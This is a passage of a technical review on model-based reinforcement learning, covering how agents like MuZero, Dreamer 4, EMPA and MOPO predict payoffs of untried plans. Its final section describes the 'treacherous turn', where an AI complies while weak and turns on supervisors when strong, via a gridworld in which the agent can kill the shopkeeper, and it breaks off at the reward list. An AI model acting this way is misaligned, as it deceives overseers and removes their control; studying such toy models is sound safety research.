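Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games in which a program generates every level. A game's rules stay the same, but its maps and backgrounds vary from level to level. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen.

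To find out what the model contributes, the researchers built a Q-learning agent with the same network and replay as MuZero but no model. A second version learned to predict rewards and values five steps ahead, as MuZero does, but did not use those predictions to plan.

They also trained MuZero with three extra *self-supervised losses*, one at a time. These train the network to predict its own future observations as well as rewards and values. With *reconstruction*, the network learns to redraw the future image from its hidden state. With the *contrastive* loss, it learns to tell the true future observation apart from unrelated ones. With the *self-predictive* loss, it learns to predict the hidden state that it will later compute from the future image.

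The table gives average scores on new levels, where 0 is the lowest possible score in a game and 1 the highest.

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that learns a model but does not plan | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

Learning a model accounts for 0.09 of the gap between Q-learning and MuZero, and planning with that model accounts for only 0.05. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better internal features rather than from planning. The self-supervised losses also added more than planning did.

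One reason may be that MuZero's ordinary training leaves too much out of the model. Anand and colleagues decoded images from the hidden states in two of the games. In Chaser, plain MuZero's hidden state held the character's exact position at the current step but lost it in predictions of later steps, while the version with reconstruction kept it. A value-equivalent model doesn't need such detail in theory, but Anand and colleagues suggest that rewards alone may carry too little information for the network to learn even the parts of the dynamics that matter to the task.

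The extra losses needed varied experience to work. They barely helped agents that trained on 10 levels, but helped considerably from 100 levels upwards. Among agents that scored equally well on their training levels, those with the extra losses generally did better on new ones, so the losses did more than speed up learning.

### New tasks for a robot arm

The same losses made little difference on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. The arm and its physics stay the same across tasks, so this tests new goals rather than new layouts. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% of attempts at new ones. The Q-learning agent succeeded in 6.8% of attempts at new tasks. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 17.7% of attempts at new tasks and Q-learning in 10.8%. With reconstruction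 added, MuZero's success rate on new tasks was 25.0% after training on ten tasks and 18.5% after training on 45.

Anand and colleagues offer several explanations. The model learned from data collected by an agent pursuing the training tasks, so it may be wrong about movements that only other tasks require. Training on rewards may also have led the model to represent features that matter to the training tasks at the expense of others. The agent also has to discover what the new task rewards, with a memory of only 15 frames.

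The last explanation seems especially important. On Meta-World, unlike Plan2Explore and DINO-WM, MuZero received no reward function or goal image for a new task, so it couldn't score plans correctly even if it predicted the arm's movements well. New Procgen levels keep the old rewards, so MuZero can use better predictions there immediately. Its low scores on Meta-World are therefore weak evidence about whether it can predict the results of untried movements.

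### A problem with a withheld combination

New levels of a game resemble the old ones, so a good policy may handle them without foresight. Miconi, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, devised a problem that the agent could not have practised. The grid world contains zombies, which chase the agent and reduce its reward by touching it, and "angels", which wander and kill zombies on contact. It also contains blocks, each of which the agent can use once to kill a creature or break down a door. The agent receives a reward of 2 for each zombie that dies.

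In the test, the agent starts in an open area with four zombies and one such block. One closed room holds the angels, and another holds a cow, which is only a distraction. The best plan is to use the block on the angels' door. The angels then come out and kill the zombies, for a total reward of 8.

Training tasks could include any two of zombies, angels and these blocks, but never all three. The agent could learn that blocks break doors and that angels kill zombies, but it never had the chance to get rid of zombies by breaking a door. The solution is a new sequence of familiar events in a new layout.

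The agent makes three imagined attempts of 30 steps each, all from the real starting position, and then one real attempt. The same recurrent network, which keeps a memory from step to step, chooses the actions in all four, so it can use what happened in the imagined attempts. Training counted only the reward from the real attempt. The researchers supplied no search algorithm, so the network had to learn what to try in imagination and how to use the results.

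An agent in this position might ignore the imagined attempts and learn reactions that are good enough for every training task. To prevent this, the researchers regularly generated 100 random tasks and measured how much the agent's reward rose between its first attempt and its last. The new tasks with the largest rise replaced the training tasks with the smallest. Over time, the training set filled with tasks in which thinking ahead raised the reward.

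In its first imagined attempt at the test problem, the fully trained agent rarely broke down the angels' door. Over the next attempts it came to favour breaking it down, and it did the same in the real attempt. But comparing the first attempt with the later ones exaggerates the benefit of thinking. Training didn't count the reward from the first attempt, so the agent wasn't trained to do well in it, and its first-attempt reward fell during training while its last-attempt reward rose. An agent that had to act immediately might have done better than this agent did in its first attempt.

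Another experiment provides stronger evidence. Without changing the network, the researchers changed the reward that the agent received in its imagined attempts when an angel killed a zombie. With the normal reward of 2, the agent opened the angels' door in 86% of its real attempts. With a reward of 0 it did so in 61%, and with a penalty of 4 in 25%. The imagined results must therefore have influenced its choice. The 61% may be reasonable, because the angels still remove a threat when their kills earn nothing. The 25% suggests that the agent also had some tendency to open the door regardless of what it imagined.

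These percentages come from an agent that used the true simulator for every imagined attempt, in both training and testing. Miconi and colleagues trained a model separately, also without the withheld combination, and substituted it for the simulator only in the final test. The agent then opened the door less often. Most of the loss came from predicting which of several possible events would happen next, which is difficult when zombies and angels move partly at random. Even the best reward stayed well below 8. The experiment shows that a network can learn to use imagined outcomes to solve a problem it has never practised, but this network learned to do so with a perfect model.

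### Subgoals that cannot be reached

Some planners break a long task into subgoals. A generative network proposes situations that the agent might aim for, and the planner looks for a chain of them that leads to the final goal. In an unfamiliar world, the network can propose situations that the agent can't bring about. This allows a form of model exploitation, in which a chain through one of those situations may look like an excellent shortcut.

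Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), finds that most planners of this kind accept the subgoals they generate without checking whether they are feasible, and behave erratically when they pursue impossible ones. Zhao distinguishes permanently infeasible subgoals from temporarily infeasible ones. A position inside a solid wall would be permanently infeasible, while a room behind a one-way door that has just closed would be temporarily infeasible, because the agent could still reach it from elsewhere.

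Agents often learn about subgoals through *hindsight relabelling*, which treats a state that a past attempt happened to reach as if it had been the target. This produces many examples of success, but every target in them was reached, so an agent that learns only from these examples has no basis for judging a target impossible.

Zhao's remedy is a second network, a *feasibility evaluator*, which estimates whether the agent can reach a proposed subgoal from its current state. The planner discards subgoals that the evaluator rejects. Zhao reports significant improvements in several kinds of planning agents. The evaluator also helps agents that use a model only to train their policy, because it can reject updates based on impossible targets.

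Like any predictor of untried plans, the evaluator has difficulty telling whether a state the agent has never reached is impossible or just untried. Rejecting everything unfamiliar would protect the planner from delusions but also stop it from finding anything new. The evaluator therefore has to generalise from the subgoals it has evidence about, and it can wrongly accept impossible subgoals or reject reachable ones.

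### Worlds with changed rules

When the dynamics change, a planner can use prediction errors to correct its model. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a JEPA model during a task. After carrying out the first part of its plan, the planner compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the new camera image. It then updates a few of the network's layers with one gradient descent step on the five most recent transitions, and plans again. It restores the original model at the end of the episode.

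In mazes that the model had never seen, a gradient-based planner succeeded 53.3% of the time with the frozen model and 66.0% with the default updates. Updating a different layer of the predictor raised the success rate to 78.7%.

Updating the model made little difference when the physics changed. When the researchers cut the mass of the object the agent steers to a fifth, cross-entropy planning with the frozen model still succeeded 82.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% under the original physics. Updating the model raised this to 86.7%. When they multiplied the damping by 20, so that the object lost speed much faster, updating raised success from 76.0% to 78.7%. Differences this small are within the variation between sets of test episodes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the frozen model might infer the new physics from the last three frames. Another possible reason is that a lighter object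 moves further after a push but in the same direction, so the model can still rank plans correctly even when its predicted distances are wrong.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, tested changes that do make the model's ranking of plans wrong. In one version of the task with the T-shaped block, they rotated the direction of every movement command by 90 degrees. If the agent needs to move straight ahead, the frozen model ranks the command "ahead" first, but that command now moves the agent sideways, and one of the sideways commands would move it ahead. The researchers give examples from several tasks in which the frozen model predicts a higher score for plan A than for plan B, although B does better in the real environment. After they updated the model, it ranked B first. They chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

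JEPA-TTT keeps its updates from one episode to the next and retrains on a growing store of experience. It updates only the network that predicts the next latent state, leaving the image encoder and reward predictor fixed. The agent also receives no rewards from the changed world. Any improvement in its plans must therefore come from better predictions of what actions do.

The table gives average task scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The column for the updated model shows the best of ten evaluations over 500 episodes, and the last column shows a model trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes under the new rules.

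| Task and change | Frozen model, old rules | Frozen model, new rules | Updated model, new rules | Model trained on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block, commands turn by 90° | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| T-shaped block, pushed block moves at 90° | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Two rooms, steering varies across the floor | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two rooms, steering varies in a grid pattern | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
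| Two-jointed arm, motor commands mixed by pose | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Two-jointed arm, another such mixture | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Robot arm, commands interfere with each other | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Robot arm, commands late and on the wrong axis | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

On average, updating raised the score from 0.267 to 0.678 and cut the error in predicting several steps ahead by 83%. Some of the improvement with the T-shaped block may be unrelated to the changed rules, since its final score was well above the original 0.27. Training that model further under the old rules also raised its score, to 0.36.

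AdaJEPA, adapted to work without a goal picture, averaged only 0.297 on the same eight changes. It discards its updates after each episode, and in most of these tasks an episode allows only about ten rounds of planning, which leaves little time to learn new controls. In a comparison with equal numbers of updates, an agent that kept its updates between episodes reached 0.729, while one that reset them reached 0.289, which supports this explanation.

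### Why this is learning from trial

At the start of the first episode, the updated model is identical to the frozen one, so it makes the same wrong predictions. It improves only after the agent has issued a command, ended up somewhere unexpected and trained on the result, so the agent did not foresee what the new controls would do. The 500 episodes amount to 25,000 steps in the changed world in three of the four tasks, and 150,000 in the task with the T-shaped block.

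Once the agent has learned how individual commands work, though, it can use that knowledge to judge plans it has not tried. It received no reward for any plan under the new rules, yet its score rose in test episodes it never trained on. Zhang and colleagues also tested a model-free agent that did receive rewards from the changed world, and it averaged 0.307 after the same number of episodes. The first agent learns the steps by trial but predicts the payoff of the sequence, so its recovery should not be treated as ordinary reinforcement of successful plans. The latent-learning rats did much the same, except that they had no old habits to unlearn.

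### Learning from plans the agent never tries

An agent that corrects its model only from its own experience can keep a wrong prediction indefinitely. Suppose the hallway has a third door that used to be locked but now leads to a box worth 20. The agent's model predicts that trying the door is useless, so the agent never tries it and never gets the evidence that would correct the prediction. The model may still become perfectly accurate about the doors the agent does use.

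Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this problem by making the model optimistic. At each update they minimise:

loss = prediction error on observed transitions + α × average predicted cost of the planner's candidate plans

The cost is the predicted distance from the goal, and training changes the model's parameters but not the plans. The second part of the loss therefore pushes the model towards predicting that the candidate plans will succeed. The number α sets the strength of this push, which increases over the episode in the standard version. If an optimistic prediction is right, the agent reaches its goal. Otherwise, the agent observes the failure, and the first part of the loss corrects the model.

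Across eight sets of changed conditions, the optimistic method raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points over the frozen model when only the predictor could change, compared with 6.9 points for AdaJEPA. Most of the changes were visual, such as blurred or darkened images, so they don't test new dynamics. On mazes with altered mass or damping, the frozen model succeeded 85.6% of the time, AdaJEPA 87.6% and the optimistic method 89.2%. In a two-room task with corrupted images, both methods did worse than the frozen model, and Mete and colleagues have no full explanation for this.

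They also reversed the sign of α to make the model pessimistic. In the two settings where they tried this, success fell from AdaJEPA's 44.7% to 32.7% in one and from its 70.7% to 60.7% in the other. The benefit seems to come from optimism itself, not just from adding a second objective.

The method deliberately makes the model overrate plans, which most remedies for model exploitation are designed to prevent. It works because a failed attempt in these simulations takes little time and yields useful information. It would be a poor choice where a failed attempt could destroy a robot. An optimistic model's predictions are also meant to help find plans that work, rather than to estimate a plan's payoff as accurately as possible.

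### Starting with a theory of the world

People can often work out a new video game within minutes, but they bring a lot of knowledge to it. They expect the screen to show objects, some of the objects to move with purpose, and something to happen when two of them touch. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called EMPA that has similar expectations built in.

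EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen and their locations, so it doesn't have to learn to see. It represents the game as a short program that states how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses. With ten kinds of objects, more than 10³⁷ such programs are possible. EMPA ranks them by Bayes' rule:

P(program | observations) ∝ P(observations | program) × P(program)

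A program becomes more probable if it predicts what EMPA has seen. Because the rules apply to kinds of objects, EMPA can learn a lot from a single event. If one box disappears when the player pushes it into a hole, a rule that boxes disappear in holes explains the event and covers every other box and hole in the game. EMPA then looks for plans by simulating them in the most probable program. To learn the remaining rules, it makes plans to bring together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch.

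Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people and with two deep model-free agents, DDQN and Rainbow, on 90 simple games. They measured how efficiently each learned:

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, while one who wins two levels in 250,000 steps scores about 0.000003.

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two thirds of them. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. In a game called Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the other three.

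The results for new levels are the most relevant to untried plans. In Butterflies, DDQN won four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but could not win the fifth within a million, because its obstacles had a slightly different shape. EMPA had learned rules that didn't depend on where the obstacles were, so it could plan around them straight away.

The comparison between learning methods isn't fair, and Tsividis and colleagues don't claim it is. People usually finish these games within 1,000 steps, when DDQN and Rainbow are still acting at random. EMPA also has an unusual advantage because its possible programs are written in a subset of the Video Game Description Language, which designers use to write games of exactly this type. The space of rules it searches is huge but suits these games very well. The result doesn't show how EMPA would perform in a world that the language describes badly, or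 in one where it had to find the objects in raw images.

How much an agent can predict "from first principles" therefore depends heavily on the principles it starts with. The Procgen results suggest that neural networks can learn some of these principles from broad experience, since the self-supervised losses helped much only when agents trained on a hundred or more levels. EMPA's designers built the principles in, and it needs far less experience of each game. But its built-in theory specifies only that something may happen when two kinds of objects touch, so EMPA still has to observe a new creature to learn whether it is harmless or deadly.

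## Training only on imagined experience

An agent can consult its model while it acts, as EMPA does, or practise in it beforehand. Suppose the agent in the hallway has learned a model of the two rooms. Before it acts again, it runs through "right, then open" ten thousand times inside the model, and each imagined payoff makes it more likely to go right. On its first real attempt, it goes right and opens the box. It isn't obvious whether this agent anticipated the payoff or learned the plan by trial and error.

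### Anticipation or practice

The agent arguably anticipated the payoff, because it never received a real reward for the plan. It arrived at its expected payoff of 9 by combining two facts it had learned on separate occasions. The number of repetitions doesn't seem to matter, since MuZero also runs many simulations before each move and nobody denies on those grounds that it looks ahead.

The argument for calling this trial and error is that the policy learned from imagined rewards exactly as it would have learned from real ones. When the agent acts, it follows the policy without looking ahead. If someone empties the box after the practice, the agent will still go right until it has practised again, even if it knows the box is empty, much like the overtrained rat that keeps pressing the lever.

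Both answers are right about part of the agent, since the model predicts and the policy learns by trial. The first matters more for whether an agent can come to prefer a plan it has never carried out, and the second for how quickly it can change which plan it prefers. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) likewise treats planning at decision time and improving a policy through simulated experience as separate uses of a world model.

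Imagined practice also lacks a safeguard of real practice, where a bad plan eventually brings a bad reward. A faulty model can give a bad plan a good reward every time, so more practice reinforces the mistake.

### How Dreamer practises

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn from imagined experience. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe its third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. DreamerV3's world model represents the present with a memory of earlier events and a short code for the current observation. One network computes the code from the memory and the observation, and another learns to predict it from the memory alone. Once those predictions are good enough, the model can run without new observations. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

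The agent then trains two more networks: an *actor*, which is its policy, and a *critic*, which estimates values. The training works as follows:

1. The program picks a moment from the agent's stored experience and encodes it.
2. The actor chooses an action.
3. The model updates the memory, guesses the next code and predicts the reward.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until it has an imagined sequence of 16 steps.
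5. It calculates a target payoff for each step and trains the critic to predict these targets.
6. It makes the actor more likely to choose actions whose target was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely to choose the others.

The target combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimates:

target = reward + γ × [ (1 − λ) × critic's value for the next state + λ × next step's target ]

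The number λ sets how much the target depends on the rest of the imagined sequence instead of the critic's estimate. Suppose λ is 0.5, the discount is 0.9 and the critic's estimate for the room with the box is still 0. The agent imagines going right and opening the box. The target for opening it is 10, so the target for going right is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.5, which is more than the 1 for going left. As the critic's estimate for the room rises to 10, the target for going right rises to 9.

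Much of the predicted payoff still comes from the critic. DreamerV3 uses a discount of 0.997, so if rewards arrive at a steady rate, the first 16 steps account for only about 5% of the payoff. The critic can learn to estimate the rest by linking many short imagined sequences, each starting from a different stored moment. But its errors also affect the prediction, as in MuZero.

DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. These results don't show how well imagined practice works by itself, because the agent kept acting in the real environment while it learned. If a plan worked only in the model, the agent could try it, fail and retrain the model on the result. The critic also learned partly from stored rewards from the real environment.

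### Dreamer 4 and recorded Minecraft play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) removed this correction. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of contractors playing Minecraft and never acted in the game during training. Its hardest task was obtaining a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

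Training had three phases. First, a network learned to predict the video from past frames and the player's actions. Next, the same network learned to imitate the players on 20 labelled tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe, and to predict when each task would bring a reward. Finally, the researchers froze the main network and improved the policy through imagined play starting from recorded moments. A penalty kept the policy close to the one learned by imitation.

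Two precautions made the model less likely to overestimate how often the agent would succeed. The part that predicts the video was not given the current task, so it could not predict a diamond just because the agent was supposed to find one. It also learned from ordinary stretches of play rather than clips selected because the player had succeeded.

The researchers then tested the agents in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. VPT is an earlier agent from OpenAI that learned mainly from 270,000 hours of online video. The next three agents imitated the contractors. The first started from scratch, the second from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and the third from Dreamer 4's world model. The third is Dreamer 4 before its imagined practice.

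| Item | VPT | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Imitation with world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
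| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

The last two columns show what imagined practice added. It made no real difference to the early items, which the agent already obtained almost every time, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. When the agent succeeded, it also made the pickaxe sooner, after 13.3 minutes on average, down from 17.0. Dreamer 4 was the only agent in the comparison to obtain a diamond, but it did so in only seven episodes (0.7%), so this result is less certain.

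Neither the model nor the policy received new information from the game between these two columns, so the improvement must have come from payoffs the agent predicted for its own imagined actions. This is good evidence that a learned model can rank untried sequences of actions well enough to improve on the behaviour in its data, even in a game as complex as Minecraft. It doesn't show that the predicted payoffs were accurate in absolute terms.

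However, the researchers supplied the overall plan. Mining a diamond was one of the tasks they had labelled in the recordings, and during the test they gave the agent a fixed list of subtasks in order, starting with ten logs and ending with diamonds. Without these prompts, the version that used the world model to imitate players made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes. Training in imagination improved how the agent carried out each subtask in unfamiliar terrain, which required putting familiar steps in a new sequence.

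Learning to predict video also helped before any imagined practice, raising the success rate of imitation for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%. Some of this gain may have come from training the world model on more of the recordings. Anand and colleagues found a similar pattern on Procgen, where learning a model helped MuZero more than planning with it.

### What the Minecraft model gets right

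To test the world model directly, Hafner and colleagues asked a person to play inside it. The player attempted 16 tasks, such as digging a pit or riding a boat, and the model simulated 14 of them correctly. The best earlier model, Oasis, simulated five. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, it often added the rest of a large structure, possibly because it had learned that people who start a wall usually finish it. An agent that practised in such a model could wrongly learn that placing a few blocks produces a whole building.

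Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4's model is far from a full clone of the game. Its context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and the items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Another experiment tested whether the model could predict the effects of actions in places where it had been trained on video alone. Minecraft has a main world and two other regions, the Nether and the End, which look very different. The model was trained on video from all three, but with the players' actions only for the main world. Adding those actions gave 76% of the improvement that adding the actions for all three regions would have given on one measure of image accuracy, and 80% on another. The model had therefore learned something general about what the controls do. It still needed video of the new region, since in an earlier trial a model trained without any video of the Nether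 predicted it poorly.

### Checking an action before taking it

Dreamer 4 doesn't use its model when it chooses an action. In *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017) tested what an agent gains by using one at that point. Their Imagination-based Planner had to fly a spaceship to its mothership past five planets whose gravity bent the ship's path. Before it fired the thrusters each time, the agent could try out possible firings in a learned model. One network decided whether to imagine or act, another proposed the firing, and a memory kept the results for later proposals.

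Agents that could not imagine actions before taking them still used the model during training to calculate how to improve their policy. They did worse than agents that could also test actions in imagination first, and performance improved as the researchers allowed more imagined actions. The agents did better still when they could imagine several steps in a row, and best when they could go back to an earlier point and try another branch.

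Practising in a model therefore doesn't give an agent all the benefits of consulting it. A policy has to compress its practice into general tendencies, whereas an agent that checks an action in the model can account for the particular planets it faces. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. The Imagination-based Planner could also learn when checking was worthwhile. When the researchers increased the penalty for imagining, it imagined less and flew worse.

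### Learning how far to trust a model

An agent that uses a faulty model needs a way to recognise bad predictions. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that learns to do this. For each possible action, the agent imagines a short sequence of events that starts with that action. A network summarises each sequence, and the policy receives the summaries along with the real observation. Because the agent trains on real rewards, it can learn which parts of a prediction are useful and which to ignore.

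The researchers tested the agent on Sokoban, in which a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. With imagined sequences of five steps, it solved 85% of levels. A standard model-free agent solved less than 60%, and a larger one solved 70%. To check that the improvement didn't come just from a bigger network or more computation, the researchers replaced the model with one that returned the current image unchanged, and the agent did far worse.

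They also gave the agent a deliberately poor model, a smaller network whose predictions had missing or duplicated objects. The agent performed about as well as before. For comparison, the researchers built a simpler agent that added up the predicted rewards and values along each sequence and favoured actions with high totals. It did about as well as the standard model-free agent when it used the good model, but its performance collapsed with the poor one. The researchers ran the simpler agent only once in this comparison, but the difference was large.

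The result shows that an agent can use a flawed model safely, but it is weaker evidence that the agent predicts payoffs. Another version of the agent, whose model predicted images without rewards, learned more slowly but eventually did nearly as well as the original. The imagined images may have served mainly as a warning, for example that a push would leave a box stuck against a wall. The agent could have learned from real experience how bad this was.

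After training only on levels with four boxes, the agent solved 53% of the harder levels with seven, compared with 23% for the standard agent. Weber and colleagues also tested the agent on a version of Minipacman with five reward schemes. They used the same model for every scheme, and the agent beat the standard agent on all five. But they trained a separate agent for each scheme, so this doesn't show that it could plan for a new goal without more training.

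### Making imagination an action

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gives the agent more control over its model. In the main experiments, the agent takes 19 imagined steps before each real move. At each step, it chooses an action to simulate and decides whether to continue from the result or return to the present. It sees summaries of what it has tried, such as the average and highest predicted payoff for each first action. It has no built-in search procedure and earns rewards only for real moves.

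In Sokoban, this agent solved 94.5% of levels after 50 million frames, while the same learning algorithm without the model solved 56.7%. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 261% of the human level, compared with 102% without the model. At the end of training, the agent still did considerably better in Sokoban when it used its imagined steps than when it followed the simple policy that the model had learned from the agent's behaviour. Hamrick and colleagues found that planning helped trained MuZero agents much less. DRC, a model-free network, solved 93% of Sokoban levels with the same amount of experience, so a separate model isn't essential for playing this game well.

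Chung and colleagues argue that rewarding only real moves prevents model exploitation. An agent gains nothing from a plan that succeeds in its model but fails in the game. This should teach it to distrust model errors that it meets repeatedly. But if the model is wrong about a plan the agent has never carried out, that error hasn't yet reduced its reward, so the agent has had less reason to learn to distrust it.

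The method also has practical limits. It requires a lot of computation and makes the agent plan for a fixed number of steps. Its model predicts a single outcome for each action, so it may not suit worlds that involve chance.

### Lowering the reward where the model is unsure

An agent that learns only from recordings can't find out that its model is wrong by trying a plan. A common defence is to lower the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, describe a method that trains a policy on imagined experience with this reward:

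penalised reward(s, a) = predicted reward(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u is the estimated error of the model for action a in state s, and λ is the size of the penalty (unrelated to the λ in Dreamer's targets). If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's payoff in the penalised model can't be higher than its real payoff.

The sticking door shows how this works. The model gives the door a 0.8 probability of opening, but the true probability is 0.1, so the model misplaces 0.7 of the probability. A wrong prediction about the next state can cost at most 0.9 × 10 = 9, so λ is 9:

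penalised payoff of "right, then open" = 7.2 − 9 × 0.7 = 0.9

This is less than the payoff of 1 for going left, so the agent correctly goes left. But suppose the model's estimate of 0.8 is right. Because the agent has never tried the door, the estimated error is still 0.7 and the penalised payoff is still 0.9, so the agent goes left again and gives up a plan worth 7.2.

The penalty therefore protects the agent by making it avoid the plans about which it knows least, whether they are good or bad. The guarantee that Yu and colleagues prove has the same character. For every policy π:

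real payoff of the learned policy ≥ real payoff of π − 2λ × total uncertainty of π

The total uncertainty is the discounted sum of u along the path that π follows in the model. If π stays close to the recorded behaviour, this sum is small, and the agent should do at least almost as well as π. The guarantee may be very weak when π differs greatly from that behaviour, even if π is excellent.

In practice, nobody knows the true error, so researchers often train several models and measure how much they disagree, as Plan2Explore does when it looks for new experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, describes methods like MOPO as typically measuring uncertainty this way, but MOPO itself uses a different measure. Each of its models predicts a range of outcomes, and u is the widest of these ranges. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement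 learning* (2024) labels this measure "max aleatory", where "aleatory" refers to randomness in the world. The measure can penalise an action whose outcome is random but well understood, and it can miss an action whose outcome every model predicts confidently but wrongly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee.

### When caution helps

The penalty usually helped in experiments. MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO, the same kind of agent without a penalty, on 11 of 12 sets of recorded movements by simulated bodies. The exception was a set of recordings of a one-legged hopper, half of which came from a fully trained agent. On that set, MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and simply imitating the recordings scored 111.9. Scores varied a lot between training runs, but MOPO clearly failed to match the good behaviour already in its data.

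The problem seems to be more general. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that, with accurate uncertainty estimates and a well-chosen λ, MOPO should only improve on the recorded behaviour. In practice, it often can't recover expert-level performance even when the recordings contain it.

The penalty still allows some new plans. Yu and colleagues also took recordings of a simulated cheetah running, replaced the original rewards with rewards for jumping while running, and trained agents on the relabeled data. Under the new rewards, the best recorded episode scored 1,809 points, while MOPO scored 4,017, MBPO 2,971 and the best model-free method 1,070. In a second task, a four-legged body that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, slightly more than the best recorded episode at 2,312, and MBPO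 scored 14.

In these tasks, some caution made it easier to find new behaviour that worked. Without a penalty for uncertainty, an agent can waste its practice exploiting errors in its model. MOPO can still accept a few uncertain steps if they lead to a large enough reward. MOReL, a similar method, ends the imagined episode as soon as the uncertainty passes a fixed limit, which also rules out brief risks that would be worth taking.

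An agent that can still act in the world has less reason to avoid uncertain plans there, because trying one can correct its model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, therefore use uncertainty in opposite ways during practice and real action. Their agent considers several possible actions, imagines a few steps after each and scores them:

score = sum of predicted rewards ± α × sum of uncertainties

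The sign is negative during imagined practice, which keeps the policy from learning from unreliable predictions, and positive in the real environment, so the agent tries actions that are both promising and uncertain. Adding this to existing model-based agents nearly doubled how fast they learned from real experience. It also improved performance by 9.6% to 32.8%, depending on the set of tasks.

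## Behaviour of agents trained without a model

A model-free agent has only a table or a network that rates actions, with no separate model for researchers to inspect or switch off. Its behaviour is therefore the first place to look for evidence that it can predict the payoff of untried plans. An online dispute about a very small video game shows how hard that behaviour can be to interpret.

### The shopkeeper gridworld

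A *treacherous turn* is a scenario in which an AI system behaves as its supervisors want while it is weak, then turns against them once it is strong enough to succeed. Stuart Armstrong's *A Toy Model of the Treacherous Turn* (2016) sketches a simple version with characters from a Zelda video game, and Michaël Trazzi's *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (2018) implements it as a program.

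The agent, Link, wants hearts. A shopkeeper wants crystals, and Link gets a heart for each crystal he puts in a hole. Link could also kill the shopkeeper and work the heart machine himself. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the map resets each time Link takes a heart. For the first 100 steps, Link's arrows kill the shopkeeper only half the time. After that he has a "bow of light", which always kills. The rewards are:

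- +1 for taking a heart
- −10 for shooting the shopkeeper without killing him
- −100 for using the heart machine while the shopkeeper is alive
- −1 for shooting at nothing or walking off the map
- −0.1 for any other action

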